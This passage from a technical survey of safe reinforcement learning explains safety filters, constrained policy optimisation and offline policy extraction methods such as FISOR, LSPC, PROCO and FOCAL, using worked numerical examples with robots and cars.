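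Adding the filter only after training causes a different problem. Suppose a robot has learned to walk straight towards a goal that lies beyond a pit. A filter added later stops it at the edge, but the policy keeps proposing to walk forward, so the robot stands there indefinitely. If it had trained with the filter, it would have found that walking forward at the edge earns nothing, and could have learned to go round. Oh and colleagues cite control studies in which such policies repeatedly triggered the filter and the system oscillated. Their theorem does not apply here, because the policy is optimal for an environment without the filter.

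### Weighting the correction by its effect on return

If retraining is not possible, the filter itself can take account of return. Lin and Xu replace ordinary distance with one based on the curvature of the action-value function $Q$:

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\;(a-\hat a)^\top W(s)\,(a-\hat a),\qquad W(s)=-\nabla_a^2Q(s,\hat a).$$

The weighted filter measures distances as longer in directions that would quickly reduce the long-run return, which favours corrections in other directions. When $Q$ is not quadratic, the result is no longer exact, but Lin and Xu bound the loss relative to the best safe action. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most $L$ and every relevant action lies within $R$ of the proposal, the loss is at most $LR^3/3$. With $L=0.3$, the bound is 0.1 for corrections of up to 1 unit and 0.8 for corrections of up to 2. The weighted filter is certain to do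 at least as well as the ordinary one when its advantage under the quadratic approximation is at least this bound.

Errors in the learned curvature add another term to the bound, and this term grows with the square root of the error. Reducing the error to a quarter therefore only halves the term.

The analysis also assumes that the proposal maximises $Q$, so that the slope there is zero. This may not have been true in Lin and Xu's drone simulation, where the proposals came from a controller that plans ahead with a model of the drone, while the algorithm learned $Q$ separately from recorded flights. If $Q$ has a slope at the proposal, even a small correction can raise or lower $Q$ depending on its direction, and the weighted distance ignores this. The drone still followed its path more closely near obstacles with the weighted distance than with ordinary projection. The safety constraints were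 soft, so the simulation does not show that the filter can guarantee safety.

### Training the filter as a network

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train the task policy with the filter in place, as the theorem requires, but the filter is itself a neural network. A safety critic $Q_h(s,a)$ first learns to estimate the worst future violation after an action, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on. The filter network then learns to turn each proposal $\hat a$ into an action $a$ that minimises

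$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\max\big(0,\;Q_h(s,a)+\delta\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ increases during training. The task policy learns from reward alone, so there is no penalty for unsafe proposals in its objective.

If $\lambda$ is large enough, the result is the same as a projection. Suppose the proposal is 5 and the estimated violation, including the margin, is $a-2$. With $\lambda=4$, the minimum is at 3, which is still unsafe. With any $\lambda$ of 6 or more, it is at 2. Proposals farther from the safe set need a larger $\lambda$.

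The same objective works when no safe action exists, where ordinary projection has no solution. The penalty then applies to every action, and the filter moves towards the one with the least predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted harm of an exact minimiser is within $D^2/\lambda$ of the minimum, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two possible actions. For one control between −1 and 1 and $\lambda=100$, this bound is 0.04. For 29 such controls it is 1.16, so a robot with many joints needs a much larger $\lambda$ for the same bound.

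A simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region. With FAITH, it reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's return. If the unfiltered policy was close to the best possible, the filtered one was at most about 3% below the best safe policy, because a safety constraint cannot raise the best return. In another task, a strong push made it impossible for the robot to both keep its balance and stay clear, and it learned to fall away from the protected region. The filter only approximates a perfect one, so neither the theorem nor a high measured safety rate guarantees that the deployed robot is safe.

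### Making the filter more permissive

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) addresses overly strict filters. Its method, PS2-RL, starts with a small set of states that engineers can prove safe, such as those close to a standstill. It then extends this set to every state from which a backup policy can safely return to the original set within a fixed time. The filter allows only actions that keep such a return possible.

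A poor backup policy makes the filter too strict. If a car must be able to stop within 2 seconds and its backup brakes at 10 m/s², the filter allows at most 20 m/s, even on an endless empty road. If the backup brakes at 5 m/s², the maximum speed drops to 10 m/s. Allowing more time to stop would also raise the maximum speed, but the filter would have more constraints to check.

PS2-RL therefore trains in two phases. The first uses reinforcement learning to find a backup policy that reaches the proven set quickly and safely, which enlarges the region where the filter lets the car drive. The second trains the task policy through a projection onto the allowed actions. The backup policy needs no safety proof of its own because the filter checks where it leads from each state.

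Yun and colleagues prove that the ideal result of the second phase is the best policy that this backup policy can certify as safe. It performs as well as the best safe policy overall only if the backup policy can certify a policy that good. In two simulated tasks, keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a quadrotor through a loop, PS2-RL was safe in every test and outperformed every method it was compared with. Unlike FAITH, PS2-RL needs a known model of the dynamics.

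Because PS2-RL treats the filter as part of the policy, action aliasing can still slow or stop its training. Yun and colleagues prove that adding the projection does not reduce the range of safe policies the network can represent, but this does not ensure that gradient descent will find the best one.

### Training towards projected actions

The squared-distance term that Markgraf and colleagues tested moves a network's proposed actions towards those the filter would return. A network that learned this well enough would no longer need the filter after training, but the networks in their TD3 experiments still needed it. In obstacle navigation, the filter intervened 82 times on average without the term and 40 times with the most effective of the four weights. On the quadrotor task, the number fell only from 200 to 170. Without the filter, the system would have carried out those unsafe proposals.

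## How does a separate model extract the best safe policy?

A network trained towards projected actions can at best reproduce the projection, including any loss of return. Extraction instead uses the critics' estimates of safety and return to calculate how often an ideal safe policy would choose each action, then trains a network to match those probabilities, so return affects the choice among safe actions.

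### The weighted target

Suppose the critics have estimated the advantage $A(s,a)$ of every action in a state $s$ and marked each action as safe or unsafe. The new policy should favour high advantages, but it should also stay close to the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, because the critics are unreliable for actions that seldom appear in the logs. A standard way to combine the two aims is to solve

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_a\pi(a|s)A(s,a)-T\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi(a|s)=0\text{ for every unsafe }a.$$

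The *temperature* $T$ is the price of departing from the logs. At the solution, moving a little probability from one safe action to another cannot raise the objective, so the derivative must be the same for all safe actions:

$$A(s,a)-T\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}-T=\text{constant}.$$

Rearranging gives the target policy,

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\;\pi_b(a|s)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)}{T}\Big)\;\mathbb 1[a\text{ is safe}].$$

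The last factor is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a state has three actions that appear equally often in the logs, and $T=1$. The unsafe action has an advantage of 2, and the two safe actions have advantages of 1 and 0. The unsafe action gets a weight of 0, and the safe ones get weights of $e^1\approx2.72$ and $e^0=1$, so their probabilities are $2.72/3.72\approx0.73$ and $1/3.72\approx0.27$.

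A safety filter can give a very different result. Suppose the policy ignores safety, and the safe action closest to the unsafe one is the less valuable of the two safe actions. The filter then moves all of the unsafe action's probability to that action.

| Action | Advantage | Target ignoring safety | The same, filtered | Safe target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, more valuable | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
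| Safe, less valuable | 0 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

The average advantage is 0.24 with the filter and 0.73 under the safe target. Deleting the unsafe action from the third column and rescaling the rest also gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. This operation is a KL projection, which is optimal here because the objective contains a KL penalty.

The target is the best safe policy only in this penalised sense, so it depends on both $T$ and the logs. With $T=0.1$ the more valuable action gets a probability above 0.999, and with $T=10$ it gets 0.52. If the logs contained that action a hundredth as often as the other safe one, its probability at $T=1$ would be about 0.03. An action missing from the logs gets zero probability.

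To train a network $\pi_\theta$ on the target, nobody needs to know $\pi_b$ or $Z(s)$. The logged actions are already samples from $\pi_b$, so it is enough to weight them:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big],\qquad w(s,a)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)}{T}\Big)\,\mathbb 1[a\text{ is safe}],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset. This is advantage-weighted regression with the unsafe actions left out.

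### Online forerunners

Weighted targets were first used in safe reinforcement learning by online methods, in which the current policy replaces the behaviour policy. The form is older than this use. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, derives it without a safety constraint as a case of *expectation maximisation*, a procedure that alternates between computing a target and fitting a model to it.

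Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, apply the idea in FOCOPS, the algorithm described earlier. Its target is

$$\pi^*(a|s)\propto\pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $A_C$ the cost advantage, $\nu$ the price of cost and $\lambda$ the temperature. The limit applies to average cost, so unsafe actions become less likely but do not disappear.

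Finding the exact $\lambda$ and $\nu$ would require summing or integrating over all actions in every state, which is impractical for a robot with many joints. FOCOPS therefore keeps $\lambda$ fixed and adjusts $\nu$ with the update rule of the Lagrangian method. The gradient for the policy network has one part that raises the probability of actions with a high $A-\nu A_C$ and another that moves the network back towards $\pi_k$. In practice, FOCOPS is close to a Lagrangian method with a KL penalty, and the idealised target mainly explains why the update has this form.

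Zhang and colleagues compared FOCOPS with CPO and two Lagrangian methods on six walking and swimming tasks with speed limits. FOCOPS earned the most reward on five of them. On Humanoid, where the cost limit was 20.1, it earned a reward of 4,530 at a cost of 18.6, compared with 3,953 at a cost of 15.8 for CPO. On HalfCheetah, a Lagrangian method earned slightly more reward but exceeded the cost limit by almost 9%. The experiments did not include PCPO.

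*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) recomputes both multipliers at every update. Its algorithm, CVPO, takes a batch of stored states, samples several actions from the current policy in each state, and estimates the return and cost of each action. It then solves a convex problem with only two unknowns, the temperature and the multiplier on cost. The solution gives the target with the highest estimated return among those that meet the cost limit and lie within a trust region around the current policy.

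In the three-action example, suppose the unsafe action has an expected cost of 1, the safe actions have an expected cost of 0, and the limit is 0.1. With the temperature held at 1, a Lagrange multiplier of 2.88 reduces the probability of the unsafe action to 0.1, and the safe actions get 0.66 and 0.24. As the limit approaches zero, the multiplier grows without bound and the target approaches the earlier one, which gives the safe actions probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

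CVPO then fits the network to the target by weighted likelihood, within a second trust region. When Liu and colleagues removed this trust region, the network overfitted to the current batch. It exceeded the cost limit on one of the three tasks they show and earned less reward on the other two.

In the main experiments, on five tasks with simulated vehicles, CVPO reached the same reward as CPO and two other methods that learn only from fresh data, with 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations over training. Much of that gap probably exists because CVPO reuses old data. But CVPO also kept to the limit better than three Lagrangian methods that reuse data, so the way it computes the target seems to help too.

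### Fitting a network is not projecting onto the safe set

PCPO starts from a policy that the network can represent and searches for a nearby one that is safe. FOCOPS and CVPO instead start from a policy that is safe according to the estimates, then fit the network to it. A poor fit can reduce return, as PCPO's correction can, but it can also break the cost limit because the fitting step doesn't check the cost.

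The guarantees reflect this. The worst-case cost bound for FOCOPS applies to the target and not to the fitted network. Liu and colleagues do bound the cost of the fitted network,

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\big[(1-\gamma)+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\gamma\big]\,\delta_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the trust region for fitting and $\delta_C$ is the largest absolute cost advantage of the new policy in any state. Compared with PCPO's bound, this one has the extra term $(1-\gamma)$ in the brackets, which allows for a fitted network that misses the estimated limit even though its target met it.

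They also prove that one bad fit need not leave later updates without a safe target. If the trust region for fitting is smaller than the one for the target, the current policy stays inside the target's trust region after the update. So if the current policy is safe and the cost estimates are accurate, the next round has at least one safe target.

When a policy can't match its target exactly, the kind of error it makes depends on the measure of closeness used to fit it. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle by moving 1 metre to the left or right, and the target gives each side a probability of one half. Many policies are Gaussian, meaning that they choose actions from a bell curve around a single mean. Fitting such a policy by weighted likelihood gives a curve centred on the obstacle with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If moving less than half a metre to either side causes a crash, the fitted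 policy crashes 38% of the time, although the target never does.

FOCOPS minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta,\pi^*)$, which penalises probability where the target has little. A Gaussian fitted this way would tend to settle on one side. But this divergence is infinite if the target gives any range of actions zero probability, because a Gaussian gives every range some probability. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, also identify the Gaussian approximation of an exponential target as a source of bias, and use a more flexible model instead.

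### FISOR: learning what is safe from logs

FISOR, a method by Zheng and colleagues, extracts a policy from a fixed dataset under a state-wise constraint. It trains a safety critic, a reward critic and a policy. Neither critic depends on the policy, so errors in the policy cannot affect the critics' estimates, which the policy learns from.

The safety critic learns $V_h^*(s)$, the worst future violation defined earlier, and $Q_h^*(s,a)$, its counterpart for a single action. The public datasets record only costs, so Zheng and colleagues set $h=-1$ in states without a cost and $h=25$ in states with one. FISOR learns $Q_h$ by repeatedly applying the *feasible Bellman operator*, which replaces each estimate with

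$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\big\},\qquad V_h(s')=\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. This operator takes the larger of the current violation and the worst future one, whereas an ordinary critic sums costs over time.

For example, a car approaches a patch of ice with $\gamma=0.99$. If it drives onto the ice, it will skid, and a step later it will crash whatever it does. The crash has a value of 25. The skid has a value of $0.01\times(-1)+0.99\times25=24.74$, and driving onto the ice has a value of about 24.48. Pulling into a lay-by, where the car stays safe, has a value of −1. The critic therefore marks the ice as unsafe two steps before the crash. The discount limits how far ahead the critic can detect danger. With these numbers, an unavoidable crash more than 324 steps away gets a value below zero and counts as safe.

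### Expectile regression

The minimum over $a'$ covers every possible action, including ones that never appear in the logs, and the critic may wrongly predict very low danger for some of these. FISOR avoids this problem with *expectile regression*, which estimates the minimum using only logged actions.

Ordinary regression minimises squared error and so finds the mean. Expectile regression gives errors on one side more weight. For reward, it chooses $V_r(s)$ to minimise the average of

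$$\big|\tau-\mathbb 1[u<0]\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q_r(s,a)-V_r(s),$$

over the logged actions. If two equally common actions have values of 1 and 0, the result is $V_r=\tau$. With $\tau=0.5$ this is the mean, and with $\tau=0.9$ it is 0.9. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the highest value among the actions that the behaviour policy takes, as Keswani and colleagues note. For safety the lowest value is needed, so FISOR reverses the weights, and the same two values give 0.1.

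FISOR uses $\tau=0.9$, which gives an estimate some way above the true minimum. Suppose half of the logged cars at the ice pulled into the lay-by and half drove on. The estimate is $0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times24.48=1.55$, which is positive, so FISOR would class the state as infeasible even though the lay-by was available. If nine in ten had pulled in, the estimate would be −0.69 and the state would count as feasible. In a small navigation task, Zheng and colleagues likewise found that a lower $\tau$ shrinks the estimated feasible region. FISOR's "largest feasible region" is thus an estimate that tends to be smaller than the true one.

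### Different goals inside and outside the feasible region

Once the critics are trained, FISOR weights each logged action by

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\big(\alpha_1A_r(s,a)\big)\,\mathbb 1[Q_h(s,a)\le0] & \text{if }V_h(s)\le0,\\[4pt]\exp\!\big(-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{if }V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

In feasible states, this is the weighted target from above with a temperature of $1/\alpha_1$. In infeasible states, the weights don't depend on reward and are larger for actions that reduce the coming violation or lead back to safety. With $\alpha_1=3$, the setting in the experiments, the safe actions in the three-action example would get 0.95 and 0.05.

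Training on infeasible states mattered a great deal. When Zheng and colleagues gave all actions in these states a weight of zero, the policy exceeded the cost limit on five of six car tasks, by a factor of up to 6.5. The full method stayed within the limit on all six.

The argument that these weights lead to the best safe policy has a gap. FISOR trains its reward critic on all logged actions, safe and unsafe, so the critic estimates the return of continuing without a safety constraint. Suppose a short road ends at a barrier. Logged cars that broke through the barrier earned 10, stopping at it earns 0, and taking a longer road earns 5. Taking the short road is safe at first because the car can still stop. The reward critic values this choice at 10, so FISOR takes the short road. The car then stops at the barrier and earns 0, whereas the best safe policy takes the longer road and earns 5.

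The paper's proof works for unconstrained reward, where every state has an action with zero advantage and choosing such an action everywhere is optimal. Under the constraint, the best safe action at the barrier has a strongly negative advantage, and a policy needs to avoid reaching that state. Training the reward critic only on actions that the safety critic accepts would avoid the error in this example.

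### A policy that can represent the target

FISOR represents the policy with a *diffusion model*, which generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. In training, the algorithm adds noise $z$ to a logged action and the network learns to predict it. FISOR multiplies the error by the weight of the action:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[w(s,a)\,\|z-z_\theta(a_t,s,t)\|^2\big],$$

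where $a_t$ is the noisy action and $t$ the noise level. Giving an action a weight of 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of it into the dataset, and a dataset with such copies follows the target distribution. Zheng and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained network samples from exactly that distribution. Earlier methods trained a second network to steer the sampling, which the weights make unnecessary.

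Unlike a Gaussian, a diffusion model can put probability on both sides of an obstacle and almost none in the middle. When FISOR used a Gaussian policy instead of a diffusion model, it exceeded the cost limit on five of the six car tasks, with costs up to 4.45 times the limit. The critics and weights were the same, so these violations came from fitting a Gaussian policy.

When the policy runs, FISOR also samples 16 actions and carries out the one with the lowest estimated danger, regardless of reward. This guards against a bad sample but moves the policy away from its target. In the three-action example with $\alpha_1=3$, the less valuable safe action has a probability of 0.05. It has a 54% chance of appearing at least once among 16 samples, and FISOR will then choose it if its estimated danger is even slightly lower than that of the other actions. Zheng and colleagues found that sampling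 more actions made the policy more conservative.

### Why a large, fixed feasible region can raise return

Every policy has its own feasible region, the set of states from which it avoids all violations. In the earlier example with 45 metres of clear road, halving the braking from 10 to 5 m/s² lowers the highest safe speed from 30 to about 21 m/s. If training judged safety by a policy that brakes this gently, the more rewarding speeds between 21 and 30 m/s would look unsafe, and the policy might never learn to use them.

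$V_h^*$ depends on the best available braking, not on the policy being trained. If the logs contain enough hard braking, the critic can mark 30 m/s as feasible from the start. Near the boundary, only hard braking satisfies $Q_h\le0$, so the extracted policy learns to brake hard when necessary.

Fixing the region also removes a reason for caution. A Lagrangian policy is penalised for expected cost everywhere, and the multiplier that sets the penalty may overshoot. In FISOR's target, a safe action close to the boundary gets the same weight as one far from it if their reward advantages are equal.

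To test the role of the region, Zheng and colleagues identified it using an ordinary cost critic instead. For the reason given earlier, small errors in such a critic make many safe states look infeasible, and the policy ignores reward in those states. The table shows four of the eight tasks. A return of 0 is the lowest in the dataset and 1 is the highest, and the cost limit is 1.

| Task | Region from cost critic | Region from safety critic |
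|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.30 at 0.44 | 0.45 at 0.03 |
| CarRun | −0.33 at 0.00 | 0.73 at 0.14 |
| DroneRun | −0.11 at 5.12 | 0.30 at 0.55 |
| CarCircle | 0.01 at 2.16 | 0.40 at 0.11 |

Return was higher with the safety critic on all eight tasks and cost was lower on six, so a region that is too small did not make the policy safer on most tasks.

The benefit depends on finding the safe region. Cheng and colleagues argue that methods with hard constraints are often conservative in online training because the largest safe set is usually unknown and the estimate is too small. A fixed dataset has a similar weakness. If no logged car brakes harder than 5 m/s², the critic has no evidence that 30 m/s is safe.

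### LSPC: a cautious policy and a search within it

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses one model for safety and another for reward. Its method, LSPC, first trains a *variational autoencoder*. The encoder turns a state and an action into a *latent code*, here a list of 32 numbers, and the decoder turns the state and the code back into an action. Training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so the decoder can generate new actions from random codes.

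LSPC weights the training data by $\exp(2(V_c-Q_c))$, where $V_c$ and $Q_c$ are critics for expected cost. An action whose expected cost is 1 below its state's value gets a weight of 7.4, and one 1 above gets 0.14. The decoder therefore learns mostly from safe actions, and reward has no influence on it. The cautious policy, LSPC-S, draws codes near zero, where the normal distribution is densest, and takes the decoded actions.

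LSPC then trains a second encoder to pick high-reward actions from those the decoder can produce. This encoder takes only the state as input and outputs a code. It is trained by advantage-weighted regression on reward while the decoder stays frozen. A squashing function keeps each number in the code between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The resulting policy is called LSPC-O.

Suppose that on an open road the decoder turns a code $z$, a single number, into an acceleration of $1+2z$ m/s², and that faster is better. With $\epsilon=0.25$, LSPC-S draws codes on both sides of zero and accelerates at 1 m/s² on average, while LSPC-O learns to output the largest code and accelerates at nearly 1.5 m/s². With $\epsilon=0.6$, LSPC-O could reach 2.2 m/s². Neither policy needs a projection, because the decoder and the range of codes already limit which actions can occur.

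Koirala and colleagues compared the two policies on 28 tasks from three benchmarks. The table gives average return and cost on the same scales as before.

| Benchmark | Tasks | LSPC-S | LSPC-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving in traffic) | 9 | 0.67 at 0.17 | 0.72 at 0.29 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 11 | 0.32 at 0.32 | 0.40 at 0.27 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 8 | 0.32 at 0.04 | 0.54 at 0.20 |

Searching for reward raised return by 7%, 25% and 69% on the three benchmarks. LSPC-O did better on 23 tasks and worse on three, and it stayed within the cost limit on all 28. The cautious policy was sometimes less safe than LSPC-O. On a two-legged walking task, it exceeded the limit with a cost of 1.28, while LSPC-O had a cost of 0.02 and a higher return.

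Part of the large gain on Bullet Safety Gym comes from a looser restriction. Koirala and colleagues set $\epsilon=0.6$ for LSPC-O on every task there except AntRun, but kept 0.25 for LSPC-S. On AntRun, where both used 0.25, return rose from 0.29 with LSPC-S to 0.44 with LSPC-O, and cost rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The search alone can therefore raise return substantially, but it may use up much of the safety margin.

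LSPC-O is trained without a cost limit, so it does not solve the constrained problem for any particular limit. Users control the cost indirectly through $\epsilon$. On one of the driving tasks, a larger $\epsilon$ increased both reward and cost, so different settings suited different limits.

A safe LSPC-S policy does not guarantee a safe LSPC-O policy either. The second encoder searches for codes with high reward and may find ones where the decoder makes mistakes. When Koirala and colleagues weakened the cost weighting in the first stage, LSPC-S had higher returns and remained safe, but the LSPC-O policy built on it had higher costs and could become unsafe. The paper bounds the loss in return and the violation of the limit, but it assumes that the cautious policy is close to the optimal one. The bounds are also loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a KL divergence of only 0.01 for each of the two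 distances, the bound on lost return is about 2,800 times the largest reward per step, while the total return can never exceed 100 times that reward.

The order of the two stages also matters. In one experiment, Koirala and colleagues trained the autoencoder for reward and the second encoder for low cost, which resembles optimising first and correcting for safety afterwards. On a running task with a speed limit, the second encoder could not find an effective low-cost policy when $\epsilon$ was small. A larger $\epsilon$ reduced cost somewhat but also reduced return. A decoder trained on high-reward actions may produce few safe ones near the centre of its code space, and codes farther out are more likely to give actions unlike those in the logs.

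## When does extraction fail or become conservative itself?

Policy extraction, the final training step, cannot recover a good safe action if the logs lack it or a critic misclassifies it as unsafe. Extraction can also produce a poor policy from accurate critics. A safety rule stricter than the task requires lowers return even if everything else works.

### Safe actions missing from the logs

An action absent from the dataset has zero probability in the target policy. If every logged driver stayed below 25 m/s on a clear motorway, FISOR's target policy also stays below 25 m/s, even where 30 m/s is safe.

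Keswani and colleagues tested how much the data matter by retraining FISOR and their own method, FOCAL, on parts of the logs. With a quarter of the trajectories, FISOR's return, again on the dataset's scale from 0 to 1, fell by 7% to 15% on the four tasks tested, and both methods stayed within the cost limit. A sample of that size probably still contains most kinds of behaviour.

Removing the risky trajectories reduced return much more on Hopper and Ant than on HalfCheetah. When FOCAL was trained only on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, its return fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 on Ant, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 on HalfCheetah. The policies trained on the full data also had zero cost, so they earned their higher return without any violations. Some of the loss may come from having less data, which the paper does not rule out because it reports no results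 for a random sample of the same size on Hopper or Ant.

### Logs without accidents

Logs that contain no violations cause the opposite problem. Suppose operators stop a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The last state before each stop looks safe, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Every logged state then has $h=-1$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ each update of FISOR's safety critic gives $0.01\times(-1)+0.99\times(-1)=-1$. The critic therefore classifies everything in the logs as safe, and FISOR trains for reward alone.

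Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, removed the unsafe data from 17 Safety Gymnasium datasets. FISOR then exceeded the cost threshold on all 17 tasks, and LSPC exceeded it on 15.

Their remedy, PROCO, generates the missing violations in simulation:

1. A large language model reads a description of the safety constraint and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the constraint.
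2. PROCO checks this function against 100 recorded unsafe samples and measures how much of the safe data it marks as unsafe. If the result is unsatisfactory, the language model tries again.
3. Several learned models of the dynamics simulate short continuations of the logged trajectories, with noise added to the actions. PROCO keeps the continuations that reach a violation.
4. The safety critic trains on the logs and these continuations, using the worst outcome that the dynamics models predict. The reward critic and the policy train only on the logs.

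The table gives average return and cost, where a cost of 1 is the threshold. CAPS is another offline method.

| Method | Without PROCO | With PROCO | Tasks within the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 at 10.70 | 0.14 at 0.60 | 0, then 15 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 at 6.99 | 0.19 at 1.44 | 2, then 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 at 4.96 | 0.11 at 0.69 | 1, then 12 of 17 |

Most of the lost return came from unsafe behaviour, but probably not all of it. With PROCO, FISOR earned 0.52 on Ant and 0.48 on HalfCheetah, with no cost on either. Zheng and colleagues, who trained FISOR on data that included violations, reached 0.89 on both tasks, also with no cost. The datasets differ, so this comparison is rough, but a cost function that also marks states near a violation as unsafe should make the policy more cautious. Xue and colleagues found that when all the recorded violations were available, adding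 PROCO reduced both return and cost.

### Errors in the safety critic

Even when the data includes violations, the critic classifies some safe actions as unsafe and some unsafe actions as safe. Keswani and colleagues ran FOCAL's trained policies and compared the critic's classification of each executed action with what happened in the rest of the run.

| Task | Steps before a violation that the critic marked safe | Steps with no later violation that it marked unsafe |
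|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 26% | 32% |
| CarCircle | 13% | 22% |
| AntCircle | 22% | 31% |
| Swimmer | no violations | 20% |
| Ant | no violations | 9% |

FOCAL samples 16 actions and executes the one with the highest estimated return among those the critic marks as safe. If the critic marks all 16 as unsafe, FOCAL ignores return and executes the one with the least estimated danger. The last column shows how often this happened. On AntCircle, it happened in almost a third of the steps that turned out to be safe.

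These figures depend on the policy as well as the critic. The critic estimates what the safest possible behaviour could still achieve, so it may correctly mark an action as safe even if the policy later causes a violation.

### How AWR magnifies errors

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses exponential weights, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in the estimated advantage multiplies the weight by $\exp(\varepsilon/T)$. At FISOR's temperature of $T=1/3$, overestimating an advantage by 0.5 multiplies the weight by 4.5, and overestimating it by 1 multiplies it by 20.

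Keswani and colleagues work out the effect for errors that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average weight is the correct weight times

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mu}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2T^2}\Big),$$

and the standard deviation of the weight, as a multiple of its average, is $\sqrt{\exp(\sigma^2/T^2)-1}$. With $T=1/3$, $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the average weight is 3.1 times too large and the standard deviation is 2.9 times the average. With $\sigma=1$, both numbers are about 90. If every action in a state had the same error, the extra factor would cancel when the target is normalised. Because errors differ between actions, a few overestimated ones can dominate the update.

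A higher temperature reduces the noise. At $T=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the average weight is only 13% too large. But a higher temperature also keeps the policy closer to the logs. In the earlier three-action example, the better safe action has a probability of 0.95 at $T=1/3$ and 0.73 at $T=1$, so making the policy less sensitive to errors also lowers its return.

The usual safeguard is to clip the weights at a maximum, which limits the noise but introduces bias. With a maximum of 100 and $T=1/3$, every action with an advantage above 1.54 gets the same weight, although without clipping an action with an advantage of 4 would get about 400 times the weight of one with an advantage of 2.

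### Using the slope of the critic

AWR is also limited because it uses the critic's values only at logged actions, and even an accurate critic would not fix this. In a continuous state space, most states appear once in the logs, with a single action. AWR can give such an example more or less weight, but the weight does not indicate which way to change the action.

The alternative is to differentiate the critic, as DDPG+BC does. It trains the policy to output actions with a higher estimated return, while a penalty keeps them close to the logged ones. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared DDPG+BC with AWR and SfBC in 15,488 training runs across eight environments. They varied the amount of data for the critics and for the policy separately to find out which limited performance.

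In experiments by Park and colleagues, which had no safety constraints, DDPG+BC almost always did best, followed by SfBC, and AWR was far behind in many cases. In a large maze, the policy step limited AWR's performance at every setting tested, so better critics would have helped little. With DDPG+BC, either the critics or the policy could be the limit, depending on the strength of the penalty. A poorly chosen extraction method can therefore produce a poor policy even from a good critic. Park and colleagues also found that data covering many situations can help a policy handle new states, even if the recorded behaviour is poor.

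FOCAL brings this approach to safe extraction. Its policy is a variational autoencoder like LSPC's, so it needs no repeated denoising. For a logged action $a$ and the network's reconstruction $\hat a$, it minimises

$$\begin{cases}\|a-\hat a\|^2-\beta_r Q_r(s,\hat a) & \text{if the critic marks the state and action as safe},\\[3pt]\|a-\hat a\|^2+\beta_h Q_h(s,\hat a) & \text{if it marks both as unsafe},\end{cases}$$

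along with the autoencoder's usual penalty on its codes. The numbers $\beta_r$ and $\beta_h$ set how far the policy may move from the logs. FOCAL skips logged actions that look unsafe in a feasible state, and examples where the two safety estimates contradict each other.

In the safe case, setting the derivative to zero gives the target

$$\hat a=a+\frac{\beta_r}{2}\nabla_{\hat a} Q_r(s,\hat a).$$

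If a logged car accelerated at 1 m/s², the estimated return rises by 2 for each extra m/s², and $\beta_r=0.2$, then the target is 1.2 m/s². FOCAL can therefore learn an action that isn't in the log, but only one close to a logged action.

It leaves the safety critic out of the objective in feasible states because the logged action there already passes the safety test. Suppose a car is travelling at 28 m/s on a road where up to 30 m/s is safe. A term that rewards lower danger would slow the car without changing whether it is safe. Leaving out the term also avoids having to choose a weight between reward and danger.

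But the reward term can push an action across the boundary. If the logged acceleration of 1 m/s² has an estimated danger of −0.1, and danger rises by 1 for each extra m/s², the target of 1.2 m/s² has a danger of +0.1 and is unsafe. The penalty for moving away from the logged action limits this overshoot but does not prevent it, so FOCAL still needs to test actions when the policy runs.

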